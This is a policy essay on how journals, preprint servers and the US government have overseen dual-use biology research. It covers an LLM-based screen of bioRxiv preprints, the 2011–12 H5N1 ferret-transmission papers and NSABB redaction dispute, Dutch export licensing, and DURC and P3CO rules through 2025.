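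In 2017, the ASM gave the National Academies annual figures for nine of its journals. About four in 10,000 submissions mentioned an agent covered by the federal dual-use policy, and the journals rejected none solely because of dual-use concerns. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* likewise reports that journals and referees hardly ever reject a paper on safety or security grounds.

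The NSABB's record is similar. It reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, and journals eventually published all of them. The six were the two 1918 papers, a study of variation among smallpox viruses, an anthrax vaccine paper and the two bird flu papers, which were by far the hardest case. The board decided that the anthrax paper, as written, might count as dual-use research of concern, but that its main problem was poor science. Correcting the methods and interpretation would probably remove the security concern.

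These counts are good evidence that security review has not become the censorship many scientists had feared, but they do not show whether journals are missing dangerous papers. The refusal rate would be near zero if dangerous papers were very rare, but also if editors could not recognise them or did not want to act. The ASM's figure also counts only papers refused solely for security reasons, so it leaves out any that an editor with security doubts rejected as dull or badly argued.

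Altered papers are even harder to count. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors have persuaded authors to remove or change details on several occasions, but the National Academies found that nobody collects such figures across journals. Authors also censor themselves. In 2013 researchers at California's health department announced a new botulinum strain but withheld its genetic information because they knew of no antidote to its toxin. A count of refusals would miss this case because the paper was published. Later work showed that existing antitoxins could block the toxin.

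The incentives favour publication. Scientists' careers depend on it, and by the time they submit a paper, the research has been paid for and done. An editor who refuses the paper accepts a definite loss to prevent a harm that may never happen, and the author can still submit it to another journal. Editors also have few people to ask for advice. The National Academies found no systematic way for them to consult government experts, and RAND's 2025 framework cites an argument that the NSABB has not given the technical help it was meant to provide on difficult cases since the bird flu dispute.

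RAND's researchers propose reviewing research earlier. A research team would answer a short set of questions about information hazards before a project begins, while it is under way, and at the end. Most projects would pass quickly. An independent body could examine the rest, with options ranging from leaving out methods to stopping the project.

### Screening preprints by machine

Authors can avoid a journal's review by posting a preprint, a paper put online before peer review. In 2017 *Preprinting Microbiology* urged preprint servers to adopt security checks like those at traditional microbiology journals. bioRxiv, the main server for biology, screens submissions, but quickly and in less depth than a journal.

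In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (May 2026), Sharma, Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much sensitive material gets through. They collected 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for terms from American and international control lists, mainly the names of pathogens, toxins and chemical agents. The search matched 2,361 papers, or 4.5 per cent. They then gave the 1,000 most recent matches to a language model, GPT-4.1.

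The model scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine came from the study's version of the dual-use categories, such as greater virulence or resistance to treatment. Three concerned pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and the researchers devised the last five to measure how much technical detail an abstract revealed. They ran the scoring three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any one criterion.

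The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. Of these, 114 met the threshold on a dual-use criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on technical detail. Only 13 met the threshold in all three groups of criteria. The most common dual-use flags were for changes in which species a pathogen infects (3.5 per cent of papers) and in which tissues (3.1 per cent).

Sharma and colleagues stress that a flag does not mean a paper is dangerous, and the breadth of the scoring criteria strongly supports this. Any research involving a pathogen that could spread widely among people meets one of the pandemic criteria, so ordinary work on Covid-19 could qualify. The model may give a score of 3 without direct evidence of a risky result, if it infers one from the design of the experiment. The instructions include a sample paper that compared how existing strains of bird flu spread among hamsters. The sample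 answer gives it a 3 for "enhancement" because differences between the strains imply a potential to adapt. By that standard, a good deal of routine surveillance would count as enhancement.

As a control, the researchers also scored 500 bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had passed over and 500 random papers from arXiv, a server that mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. Both groups scored close to zero, which shows that the model can distinguish work on dangerous pathogens from work on other subjects. The test does not show whether the model can separate risky from harmless research on the same pathogen, which a useful screen must do. Testing that would require experts to rate a large sample by hand, which nobody has yet done for the study.

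The scores were also unstable. To measure agreement between runs, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers generally want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 on eight of the 17 criteria and 0.80 on none. A second model, which read the same keyword-matched papers, gave an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. A server's list of suspect papers would therefore depend heavily on which model it used.

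The system can also miss papers. A keyword search does not find work described in unfamiliar terms, and neither stage covered the full text, which contains the methods. Sharma and colleagues say they are releasing their annotated dataset so that others can check it. That is normal scientific practice, but a ranked list of the most worrying preprints is an attention hazard of the kind Bostrom described.

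How many papers a screen flags depends heavily on what triggers it. The share of bioRxiv papers that matched the study's keyword search was more than a hundred times the share of ASM manuscripts that mentioned a dual-use agent, even though bioRxiv covers all of biology and the ASM only microbes. This is probably mainly because the search included common subjects such as influenza A and the virus that causes Covid-19, whereas the federal policy then covered only 15 agents.

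### Too many papers for the reviewers

GPT-4.1 would flag about 550 papers over two years, or 23 a month, if its flagging rate held for all 2,361 keyword matches. A small group of experts could read that many, though the NSABB reviewed only six in seven years. The larger problem is the growth in submissions, which arXiv faced in the autumn of 2026.

arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The last of these months also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. AI tools now help authors to analyse data, write code and draft the papers themselves. In the server's artificial intelligence category, submissions grew more than sixfold in two years.

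On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Earlier measures had not been enough. In the previous twelve months, arXiv had stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review, required new authors to be endorsed by an established author, and threatened one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work.

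The cap limits volume, and arXiv's moderators, who are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects, mainly check for scholarly quality and relevance, not possible misuse. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the server's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time with poor papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. A security check would need people with rarer knowledge and would add to the same queue.

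Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of scientific publication depend on how much time moderators have, and that even rejected papers count towards an author's limit. The objection would apply more strongly to compulsory security review, because a limit per person does not separate dangerous results from important ones. A prolific laboratory may produce several important results in a month, and an occasional author may produce one dangerous result. The cap has also not reduced total submissions. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

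## The H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The NSABB reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012 and advised journals to leave the details out of only two. Both described bird flu viruses that scientists had altered so that they spread through the air between ferrets. The board's advice became public in December 2011. The board had reversed it by the end of March 2012, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

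### What the two laboratories had shown

The H5N1 strain of bird flu began infecting people in China in 1997. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. That is a death rate of 59 per cent, though the figure is disputed because it leaves out infected people who never saw a doctor. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, and nobody knew whether it could ever spread easily between people.

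The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, paid several researchers to find out which genetic changes would let H5N1 spread easily among mammals. If such changes were likely to arise in nature, the government might put more money into vaccines and drugs against the virus. If they were impossible, it could spend the money on more pressing threats.

Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison led two of the groups. They worked independently and used different methods, but both used ferrets because flu affects them in some of the same ways it affects people. Each group produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Kawaoka's virus, a hybrid of H5N1 and the strain behind the 2009 flu pandemic, killed none of the ferrets. Fouchier's was a modified H5N1, and scientists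 later disagreed sharply about how dangerous it was.

The experiments showed that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and that a few genetic changes might be enough. They did not show how likely those changes were to occur in nature, or how either laboratory virus would behave in people.

### The advice to redact

*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, before any security review. He said that a "stupid" experiment had worked and called the product "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. A press statement by the NSABB (2012) dates both submissions to October. The journals and their referees recognised the security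 problem, and the government referred both papers to the NSABB that autumn.

The board was unanimous, and its members later explained their reasons in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the potential harm was unusually large and outweighed the benefits of full publication, because the details could help a person, group or government make a similar virus. They wanted the journals to report the basic result, so that health authorities could prepare, but leave out the methods and the specific mutations. The board worried less about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

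The Department of Health and Human Services agreed with the advice, which was not binding, and passed it to the authors and editors. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on 20 December, said the government was working on a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. Both journals held the papers back. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* would make the cuts only if the government produced a "written, transparent plan" for supplying the details to every responsible scientist who asked.

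### A pause after the experiments

On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make dangerous H5N1 viruses more transmissible between mammals, and on all experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH and other American agencies agreed to observe the pause in their own laboratories and in research they funded. The researchers later extended the pause, and it ended in January 2013.

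Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, called this "an Asilomar moment". The comparison only partly fits, because Berg's committee asked biologists to wait before doing the experiments that worried it, whereas the flu researchers stopped after theirs had succeeded. The pause delayed follow-up work and gave governments time to talk, but it could not change what the two manuscripts already contained. NSABB members had also discussed a moratorium on communicating such results widely, which would have been closer to what Szilard wanted in 1939.

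### The meeting in Geneva

On 16 and 17 February the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, some of them from countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security they read the full and redacted versions of the papers and heard from the researchers. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers and that full publication was preferable for public health. They wanted publication to wait until someone had explained to the public why the research mattered and experts had reviewed the safety of further work. The WHO's report, reprinted by the National Academies, recommended leaving the altered viruses where they were in the meantime.

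The group's judgement on redaction deserves more weight than its judgement on risk. The WHO had invited people directly involved in the research or its oversight and asked them to find practical solutions rather than debate the wider issues. They were well placed to judge whether laboratories around the world could share the redacted details and keep them secret, but less able to judge whether a terrorist could use them.

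### Why the redaction plan failed

A redaction plan needed someone to decide who could have the details, send them securely to laboratories in many countries, and stop the recipients from passing them on. The Geneva group knew of no practical way to do this and thought nobody could set one up quickly. Ken Berns, an NSABB member, told Holtcamp there was no good international mechanism for forwarding the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

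Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless they are classified or another exemption applies. The 2017 National Academies report explains that this covers information the government holds but does not own. An agency that kept the unclassified details to share with approved laboratories might therefore have had to release them to anyone who asked. The government could have avoided this problem by never holding the details, but then someone outside it would have had to vet the applicants.

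Export law created a second difficulty. Fundamental research that scientists are free to publish is exempt from American export controls, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the exemption does not cover research funded on condition that the government can review the results for national security. If an agency decides that part of a study should not leave the country, the authors may need a licence to describe that part to a foreigner, even one who works in the United States. Scientists who published everything therefore faced fewer restrictions than those who tried to share the sensitive part carefully. This was especially important for bird flu because many of the people with the best claim to the details worked abroad, in affected countries.

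Any of those countries that had supplied viruses might also have refused to send more if the results were censored. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO member states adopted in May 2011, countries share samples of flu viruses and receive a share of the benefits from research on them. Fouchier and Kawaoka had obtained their samples through an earlier WHO network, so the new terms did not strictly govern their work.

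Even a working system might have provided little protection. The Geneva group pointed out that both teams had used familiar methods, so knowledgeable scientists could probably work out what the editors had removed. The NSABB also wanted to publish the most important fact, that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals at all. In Bostrom's terms, the idea hazard would have remained, and redaction would have reduced the data hazard only for readers who lacked the skill to fill in the gaps and who may also have lacked the skill to use the full paper.

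### The second vote

The researchers had also given new data and explanations at the Geneva meeting, and NIH asked both to revise their manuscripts accordingly. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Its members read the new versions, questioned the authors, and heard a classified security briefing and unpublished information about the virus in the wild. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's once he had made some scientific clarifications.

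In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), NSABB said it would support unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant risk in the near term, or unless the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority thought the revised papers met this standard because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters concluded from the same Fouchier manuscript that his virus appeared to be as dangerous as the natural strain it came from. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains.

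Eighteen experts could not agree on what the experiment had made, even with Fouchier there to answer questions. Fouchier's account had also changed. In Malta he had called the virus one of the most dangerous possible, but according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of his findings, it spread less easily than seasonal flu and caused milder disease. His early description may have influenced the first vote.

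It is unclear how much the board changed its mind about the danger and how much it gave way to practical obstacles. The board listed several considerations, including pandemic preparedness and international relations, but did not say how much weight it gave each. Berns mentioned both a lower estimate of the risk and the failure of redaction. Another explanation, linked to Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, was that NIH had slanted the agenda of the second meeting. NIH rejected this in a letter of 25 April, according to *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's research centre publishes.

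Partial publication was no longer practical, so the members were in effect choosing between publishing Fouchier's results and suppressing them. Some of the twelve might have preferred a restricted version if one had been possible. The board urged the government to quickly build a system for controlled access because it expected other results to need one very soon.

About three weeks after the vote, NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The dispute had delayed both papers by several months, although peer review and revision would have taken some of that time anyway. *Nature*'s editors had also commissioned their own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. They decided that they would no longer consider cutting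 key details from a paper or sharing them only with chosen readers.

### Benefits and dangers

The main argument for publication was that it would help health authorities spot a dangerous strain early. The genetic changes that Fouchier's group identified had each turned up separately in natural H5N1 viruses, so laboratories could watch for them appearing together. The Geneva group thought this would improve surveillance and might help with vaccines. The NSABB majority added that the findings could guide decisions about which vaccines to develop and stockpile, and feared that secrecy would damage cooperation with other countries. Kawaoka suggested broader monitoring that would look for the traits mutations give a virus, instead of looking for a fixed list of mutations.

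The dissenters doubted that any of this would help soon. They argued that natural viruses might evolve along different paths than laboratory ones, and that a published list of mutations could distract researchers from more important ones. They also considered surveillance too poor to catch a highly transmissible strain before it had spread. This seems their best argument, and the majority partly conceded it by saying that scientists needed to do more research to validate the proposed uses. The long-term benefit is easier to defend, because the results gave other scientists a starting point for studying how flu viruses move between species.

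The case against publication rested largely on the risk of misuse. All the members of the NSABB made this case in their first review, and *The New York Times* warned in an editorial of "an engineered doomsday", according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. A paper can let people repeat an experiment that they could not have devised. But anyone trying to repeat these experiments would still have needed considerable technical skill, and could not have known how the resulting virus would behave in people.

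Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, believed that nobody should have done the research. He warned that a serious accident with an engineered pathogen would provoke a harsh public reaction against all biomedical research. Supporters replied that both laboratories had followed accepted safety rules, but even laboratories licensed to handle dangerous pathogens have had accidental releases. Withholding the papers could at most have discouraged others from doing similar work. Because it could not have made Fouchier's or Kawaoka's laboratory safer, a publication review was a poor way to address Ebright's concern.

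### The Dutch export licence

The American government could only advise Fouchier, but the Dutch government claimed the power to stop him from publishing. European Union rules require a licence to export certain dual-use items, including highly pathogenic bird flu viruses. The Dutch authorities applied these rules to information about the virus as well, and told Fouchier that he needed a licence to publish in *Science*. Dutch parliamentary committees discussed the case with three members of the government on 8 March 2012, according to a parliamentary record.

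The rules exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public. A Dutch official said in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* that the government had concluded, after a detailed analysis, that the research exemption did not apply. Fouchier replied that his group would never seek an export permit for a journal manuscript, because it did not want to set a precedent. He faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He eventually applied, and the government granted the licence before the paper appeared.

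The Erasmus Medical Center then sued to establish the principle. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government. *Don't let fear of bioweapons kill off science* (2013), a hostile commentary, gives two of the court's reasons. The court held that making an airborne virus was a practical aim, so the work was not basic research. It also held that although the techniques were public, Fouchier had combined them to obtain something new. Under the first reason, much experimental biology could count as applied science, since biologists often have to make or alter something to study it. The second is close to Judge Warren's reasoning in 1979 about Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article.

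Fouchier told CIDRAP News (*Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*) that the ruling could affect every country in the European Union and hundreds of papers a year. He also pointed out that the European list did not mention H7N9, another strain of bird flu, so by his reading the ruling did not apply to similar experiments with it. This difference in coverage had little to do with which experiment was riskier, a common weakness of list-based rules.

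Erasmus appealed, and on 15 July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding the main question. The judges said that because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, there was nothing left to dispute, and the lower court should not have taken the case. That August, the Dutch government told a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention that the proceedings had vindicated its approach. This was a generous interpretation, given that the ruling had been annulled, but the appeal court had not rejected the licence requirement either. It is still unsettled whether such work counts as basic research and whether a new combination of public techniques is itself public. To get an answer, a scientist would probably have to be refused a licence, or publish without one and risk prosecution.

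In *Setting the Publication of Dual-Use Research Under the Export Authorisation Process*, Charatsis uses the H5N1 case to consider whether export control is the right tool. An official who licenses the sale of a machine can ask who is buying it and why, but anyone can read a journal article, so the official can only approve publication for everyone or for no one. The NSABB had faced nearly the same choice once redaction failed.

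### Review at the last moment

NIH did not realise that the results raised a dual-use problem until the scientists had submitted their papers, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is surprising, because a reviewer could have seen from the proposals that successful results would be sensitive. Fouchier and Kawaoka were looking for changes that would make H5N1 more transmissible, and they found some, whereas the Australian researchers who made the lethal mousepox strain had been looking for something else.

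The NSABB had recommended a system for spotting such projects early, but the government had not put one in place when the papers arrived. Early screening need not have been a great burden. Holtcamp describes a survey of 3,444 annual progress summaries submitted to NIH in 2009, in which an initial screening flagged about 100 projects, or 2.9 per cent, for dual-use potential. In a second survey, of 734 research registrations, researchers first flagged 1.6 per cent as possible cases of greater concern and dismissed all of them after a closer look. The second survey is a little less reassuring than it seems, because its reviewers had to judge how readily someone could use the results to cause harm, and the NSABB could not agree on that question in 2012.

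An early reviewer would also have had more options. The six dissenters accepted Kawaoka's paper because of the strains he had used, and a funder can ask for a less dangerous strain before the work begins. It can also decide in advance who will see the results, or decline to fund the experiment. A safer design might have answered the scientific question less well, and a reviewer inside NIH would have had to challenge research that NIH wanted. But by late 2011 the viruses existed, researchers at a conference had heard about them, and the remaining choices were to publish the papers in full, remove details from them or suppress them.

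On 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second meeting, the government issued its first general policy on reviewing such research. In April it amended the NSABB's charter, removing the board's power to review and advise on specific experiments that raised new or especially complex dual-use problems. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the board, wrote two years later that there was still no consensus on how to oversee dual-use research (Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*).

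## United States oversight of dual-use biology from 2012 to 2025

In response to the H5N1 dispute, the United States government issued a policy on 29 March 2012 that required federal agencies to check proposals and progress reports for dual-use research of concern (DURC). This moved the review of dangerous biology from the finished manuscript to the grant. A second policy, released in September 2014 and in force a year later, gave universities and other research institutions much of the same work.

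### Fifteen agents and seven effects

Both policies covered a project if it used one of 15 listed agents and produced, aimed to produce or could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven listed effects. *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) lists agents including the Ebola and smallpox viruses, highly pathogenic bird flu, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and botulinum toxin.

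In general terms, the seven effects were making an agent more harmful; making immunity or vaccination against it less effective without a clinical or agricultural reason; making it resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection; making it more stable or easier to spread; changing which species or tissues it infects; making a population more susceptible to it; and recreating a listed agent that had died out.

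A project had to meet both parts of the test, so research with a listed effect was not covered if its agent was not listed. The Australian mousepox experiment of 2001 had one of the seven effects, because the virus overcame vaccination, but mousepox was not among the 15 agents. Horsepox was not on the list either.

Before the 2014 policy became final, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public whether to widen its scope. OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) reports that 11 of the 18 comments on this point favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven favoured a broader one. One commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research that had one of the seven effects, which would have made the policy risk-based. OSTP kept the list because this kind of review would be new to many institutions,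 but promised to reconsider later.

When research met the definition of DURC, the funding agency and the institution had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk. They could change the experiment, add safety measures, test whether existing drugs and vaccines still worked, or decide in advance how and when to publish. If these measures were not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or refuse to fund it. By June 2017, no agency had reported using redaction in such a plan, according to the National Academies. The 2012 policy also did not create a system for sharing redacted details, which the H5N1 dispute had shown to be necessary.

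### One project under review

Suppose a poultry company pays a veterinary school to study whether highly pathogenic bird flu could evolve to escape a vaccine for chickens. The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014) still applies to the project because the school receives federal money for other life sciences research.

The lead scientist must notify the school's review committee as soon as the research involves bird flu, and say whether it is likely to have any of the seven effects. A virus that escapes a vaccine arguably fits the effect about resistance to treatment or prevention, which has no exception for work with an agricultural reason. The effect about weakening vaccines does have that exception, so the scientist might argue that it does not apply. The committee, which must have at least five members, makes the final decision.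 Members who are involved in the project or have a direct financial interest in it must step aside.

If the committee finds that the project has a listed effect, it decides whether the project is DURC. Here it would ask whether someone could directly misapply the results to threaten agriculture on a large scale. If not, the school reports the finding to the government and the special oversight ends. If so, the school reports this within 30 days of the committee's decision and submits a draft plan within 90. Because a company is funding the project, the school sends its report to NIH, which passes it to a suitable agency. That agency has 30 days from receiving the draft plan to respond and 60 to finalize it. The work should not proceed without an approved plan, so the project could wait about five months. The committee then reviews the plan at least once a year.

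The school could avoid all this by using a weakened strain that the government exempts. The exemption gives researchers a reason to choose a safer design if a weakened virus can answer their question. A DURC finding doesn't forbid the project, and NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014) explains that it doesn't mean scientists should abandon the research or keep it secret.

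The first step is the weak point because it relies on the lead scientist to recognise and report the project. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal funding for the project and for its other life sciences research, but only if someone noticed the violation.

### The funding pause of 2014

Accidents in government laboratories soon led officials to extend oversight beyond the list of 15 agents. In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing the bacteria were dead. In July researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, but together they weakened confidence that good laboratories could contain what they made.

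On 17 October, three weeks after releasing the policy for institutions, the government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function studies. The pause covered projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). The SARS and MERS viruses, which are coronaviruses that cause severe respiratory disease, were not among the 15 agents. The pause also covered every kind of influenza, while the list included only highly pathogenic bird flu and the reconstructed 1918 virus. It did not cover tests on natural viruses unless the tests were likely to enhance them. It also would not have covered the veterinary school's project unless the altered virus was likely to become more dangerous to mammals.

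The pause was less strict for research already under way. By November 2014, the government had stopped work done under contract but was asking scientists with grants to pause voluntarily (U.S. Government, 2014). The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project by stating in writing that it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, NIH director Francis Collins later gave the total as 21 and said that 10 of them had eventually received funding through exemptions. Nearly half the projects therefore passed a demanding test, either because the pause had caught a good deal of useful work or because NIH applied the test generously, and it is unclear from the totals alone which explanation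 is right.

Officials had planned to finish a new policy in less than a year. The NSABB was supposed to deliver its advice within six months but took 19, during which it commissioned a 1,000-page study of risks and benefits. OSTP issued guidance to agencies in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, issued its own framework in December. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December, after 38 months.

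### The 2017 framework for pandemic pathogens

The HHS framework is usually called P3CO, for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". It had no list of agents. It defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to be highly transmissible and to spread uncontrollably among people, and also likely to be highly virulent and to cause serious illness or death. Such a pathogen counted as "enhanced" if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence. Viruses found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

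A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review at the funding agency. If the agency wanted to fund it and thought the work could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, it referred the proposal to a multidisciplinary group at HHS. The group applied eight criteria. The research had to be scientifically sound and ethically justifiable, and the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic. The possible benefits had to justify the risks, and there could be no equally effective and safer way to answer the question. The laboratory had to be able to work safely and respond to accidents, the scientists were expected to communicate the results responsibly, and the type of funding had to allow continuing oversight. HHS then gave the agency a recommendation, which The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO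 says* describes as non-binding.

Richard Ebright, who had opposed the H5N1 experiments, objected that the criteria did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, saw the framework as a small step forward but thought the criterion about safer alternatives was nearly empty. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, he pointed out that only a dangerous experiment can show with certainty whether a particular natural strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets. A scientist asking that question can always say that no safer method would answer it, so reviewers would have to make the harder judgment of whether the answer was worth having.

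Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wanted to know how reviewers would weigh risks against benefits, and would have liked to see the framework working before the pause ended. Michael Osterholm, a former NSABB member, was more worried that the framework did not specify which results scientists could publish openly and which they should share only with people who needed them.

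### Four projects in seven years

Only four projects reached the HHS group, according to *Research Reviews*, a page kept by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that coordinated the reviews. Two were bird flu projects that NIH had approved before the 2014 pause and referred to the group in 2018. The group accepted both with changes meant to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. It also concluded that neither project could use a safer method that was equally good, as Lipsitch had predicted, though two cases are weak evidence for that prediction.

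The group rejected the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two projects. One, referred in 2019, was part of a network of influenza research centres, and NIH funded the project without the rejected work. NIH funded no part of the other, which was referred in 2024. The reviewers were therefore willing to reject work, but the small number of proposals they saw mattered more.

One reason may be the narrow definition, which required a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The NSABB warned in a draft report in early 2023 that this emphasis could lead officials to overlook some dangerous research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. Another is that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated", the phrase used to decide which proposals an agency had to refer. The Government Accountability Office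 (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that agencies could interpret the phrase subjectively and inconsistently, so HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should.

Some scientists may also have changed their plans to avoid the review. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that when a committee at NIH's infectious disease institute decided that a proposal needed HHS review, the applicants could instead drop or modify the work that required it. Such changes might be P3CO's main effect, but there is no public count of them.

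### Secrecy, independence and private money

HHS published the outcomes for the four projects but not the names or qualifications of the people who had reviewed them. It also withheld the two rejected proposals because it had not funded the work. Outsiders therefore could not compare the approved research with the rejected proposals. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS explain who took part in the reviews, what expertise they had and how they applied the criteria. HHS had not done so by December 2025.

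Keeping some details secret is reasonable, since describing a rejected experiment could create an information hazard. That reason doesn't apply to the reviewers' qualifications or to totals. HHS already gives the White House figures on the listed agents, along with a summary of risks and precautions. FDA officials told GAO they did not publish such information because nobody required them to, while officials at the CDC and ASPR supported releasing more.

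Critics also objected that agencies were judging their own grants. NIH chose the research it wanted to fund, decided which proposals to refer for review, and made the final decision after advice it did not have to follow. This arrangement fits poorly with GAO's standard for effective oversight, under which the overseer should be structurally separate from what it oversees. The HHS review group was outside NIH, but it could review only what NIH sent. In March 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to give the decision on high-risk research to an independent board.

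The DURC policies left a smaller gap for privately funded research than people often suggest. The 2014 policy covered such research with the 15 agents at any American institution that also took federal money for life sciences research, as in the veterinary school's case, but not at a company that took none. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) nevertheless states that earlier policies had not covered research without federal funding. P3CO applied only to research that HHS funded or proposed to fund. For a company outside both policies, the main federal control was the select agent programme, the registration scheme for listed pathogens and toxins.

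That programme is also difficult to apply to new diseases. HHS officials told GAO that listing the virus that causes Covid-19 would have burdened the clinics and laboratories testing and treating patients, and the law lets HHS suspend the requirements for no more than 60 days in an emergency. In November 2021 HHS listed only certain laboratory-made hybrids that combine that virus with the original SARS virus. This was a sensible compromise, but it left other experiments on the Covid-19 virus outside the programme.

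### Rules outside the United States

American DURC policies apply through American funding, so they do not cover foreign laboratories that receive none, and no international body has the power to fill the gap. The Netherlands used export licensing to control Fouchier's paper. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires a licence for work with most dangerous human pathogens, whoever funds it. In 2022 the World Health Organization published a *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, which covers laboratory safety and security and the oversight of dual-use research. It is addressed to governments, funders, institutions, publishers and scientists, and each country can adapt it to its own laws and resources. The framework is broader than the American policies in subject and audience, but it is voluntary.

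### The 2024 policy and what institutions made of it

In May 2024 OSTP published a single policy to replace the separate rules for DURC and for enhanced pandemic pathogens. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. It covered all the select agents and some other dangerous pathogens, instead of just 15 agents, and listed nine effects instead of seven. It also loosened the definition of a pandemic pathogen, much as the NSABB had advised, so that a pathogen likely to spread widely and cause moderate disease could qualify. Institutions would therefore have had to assess many more projects.

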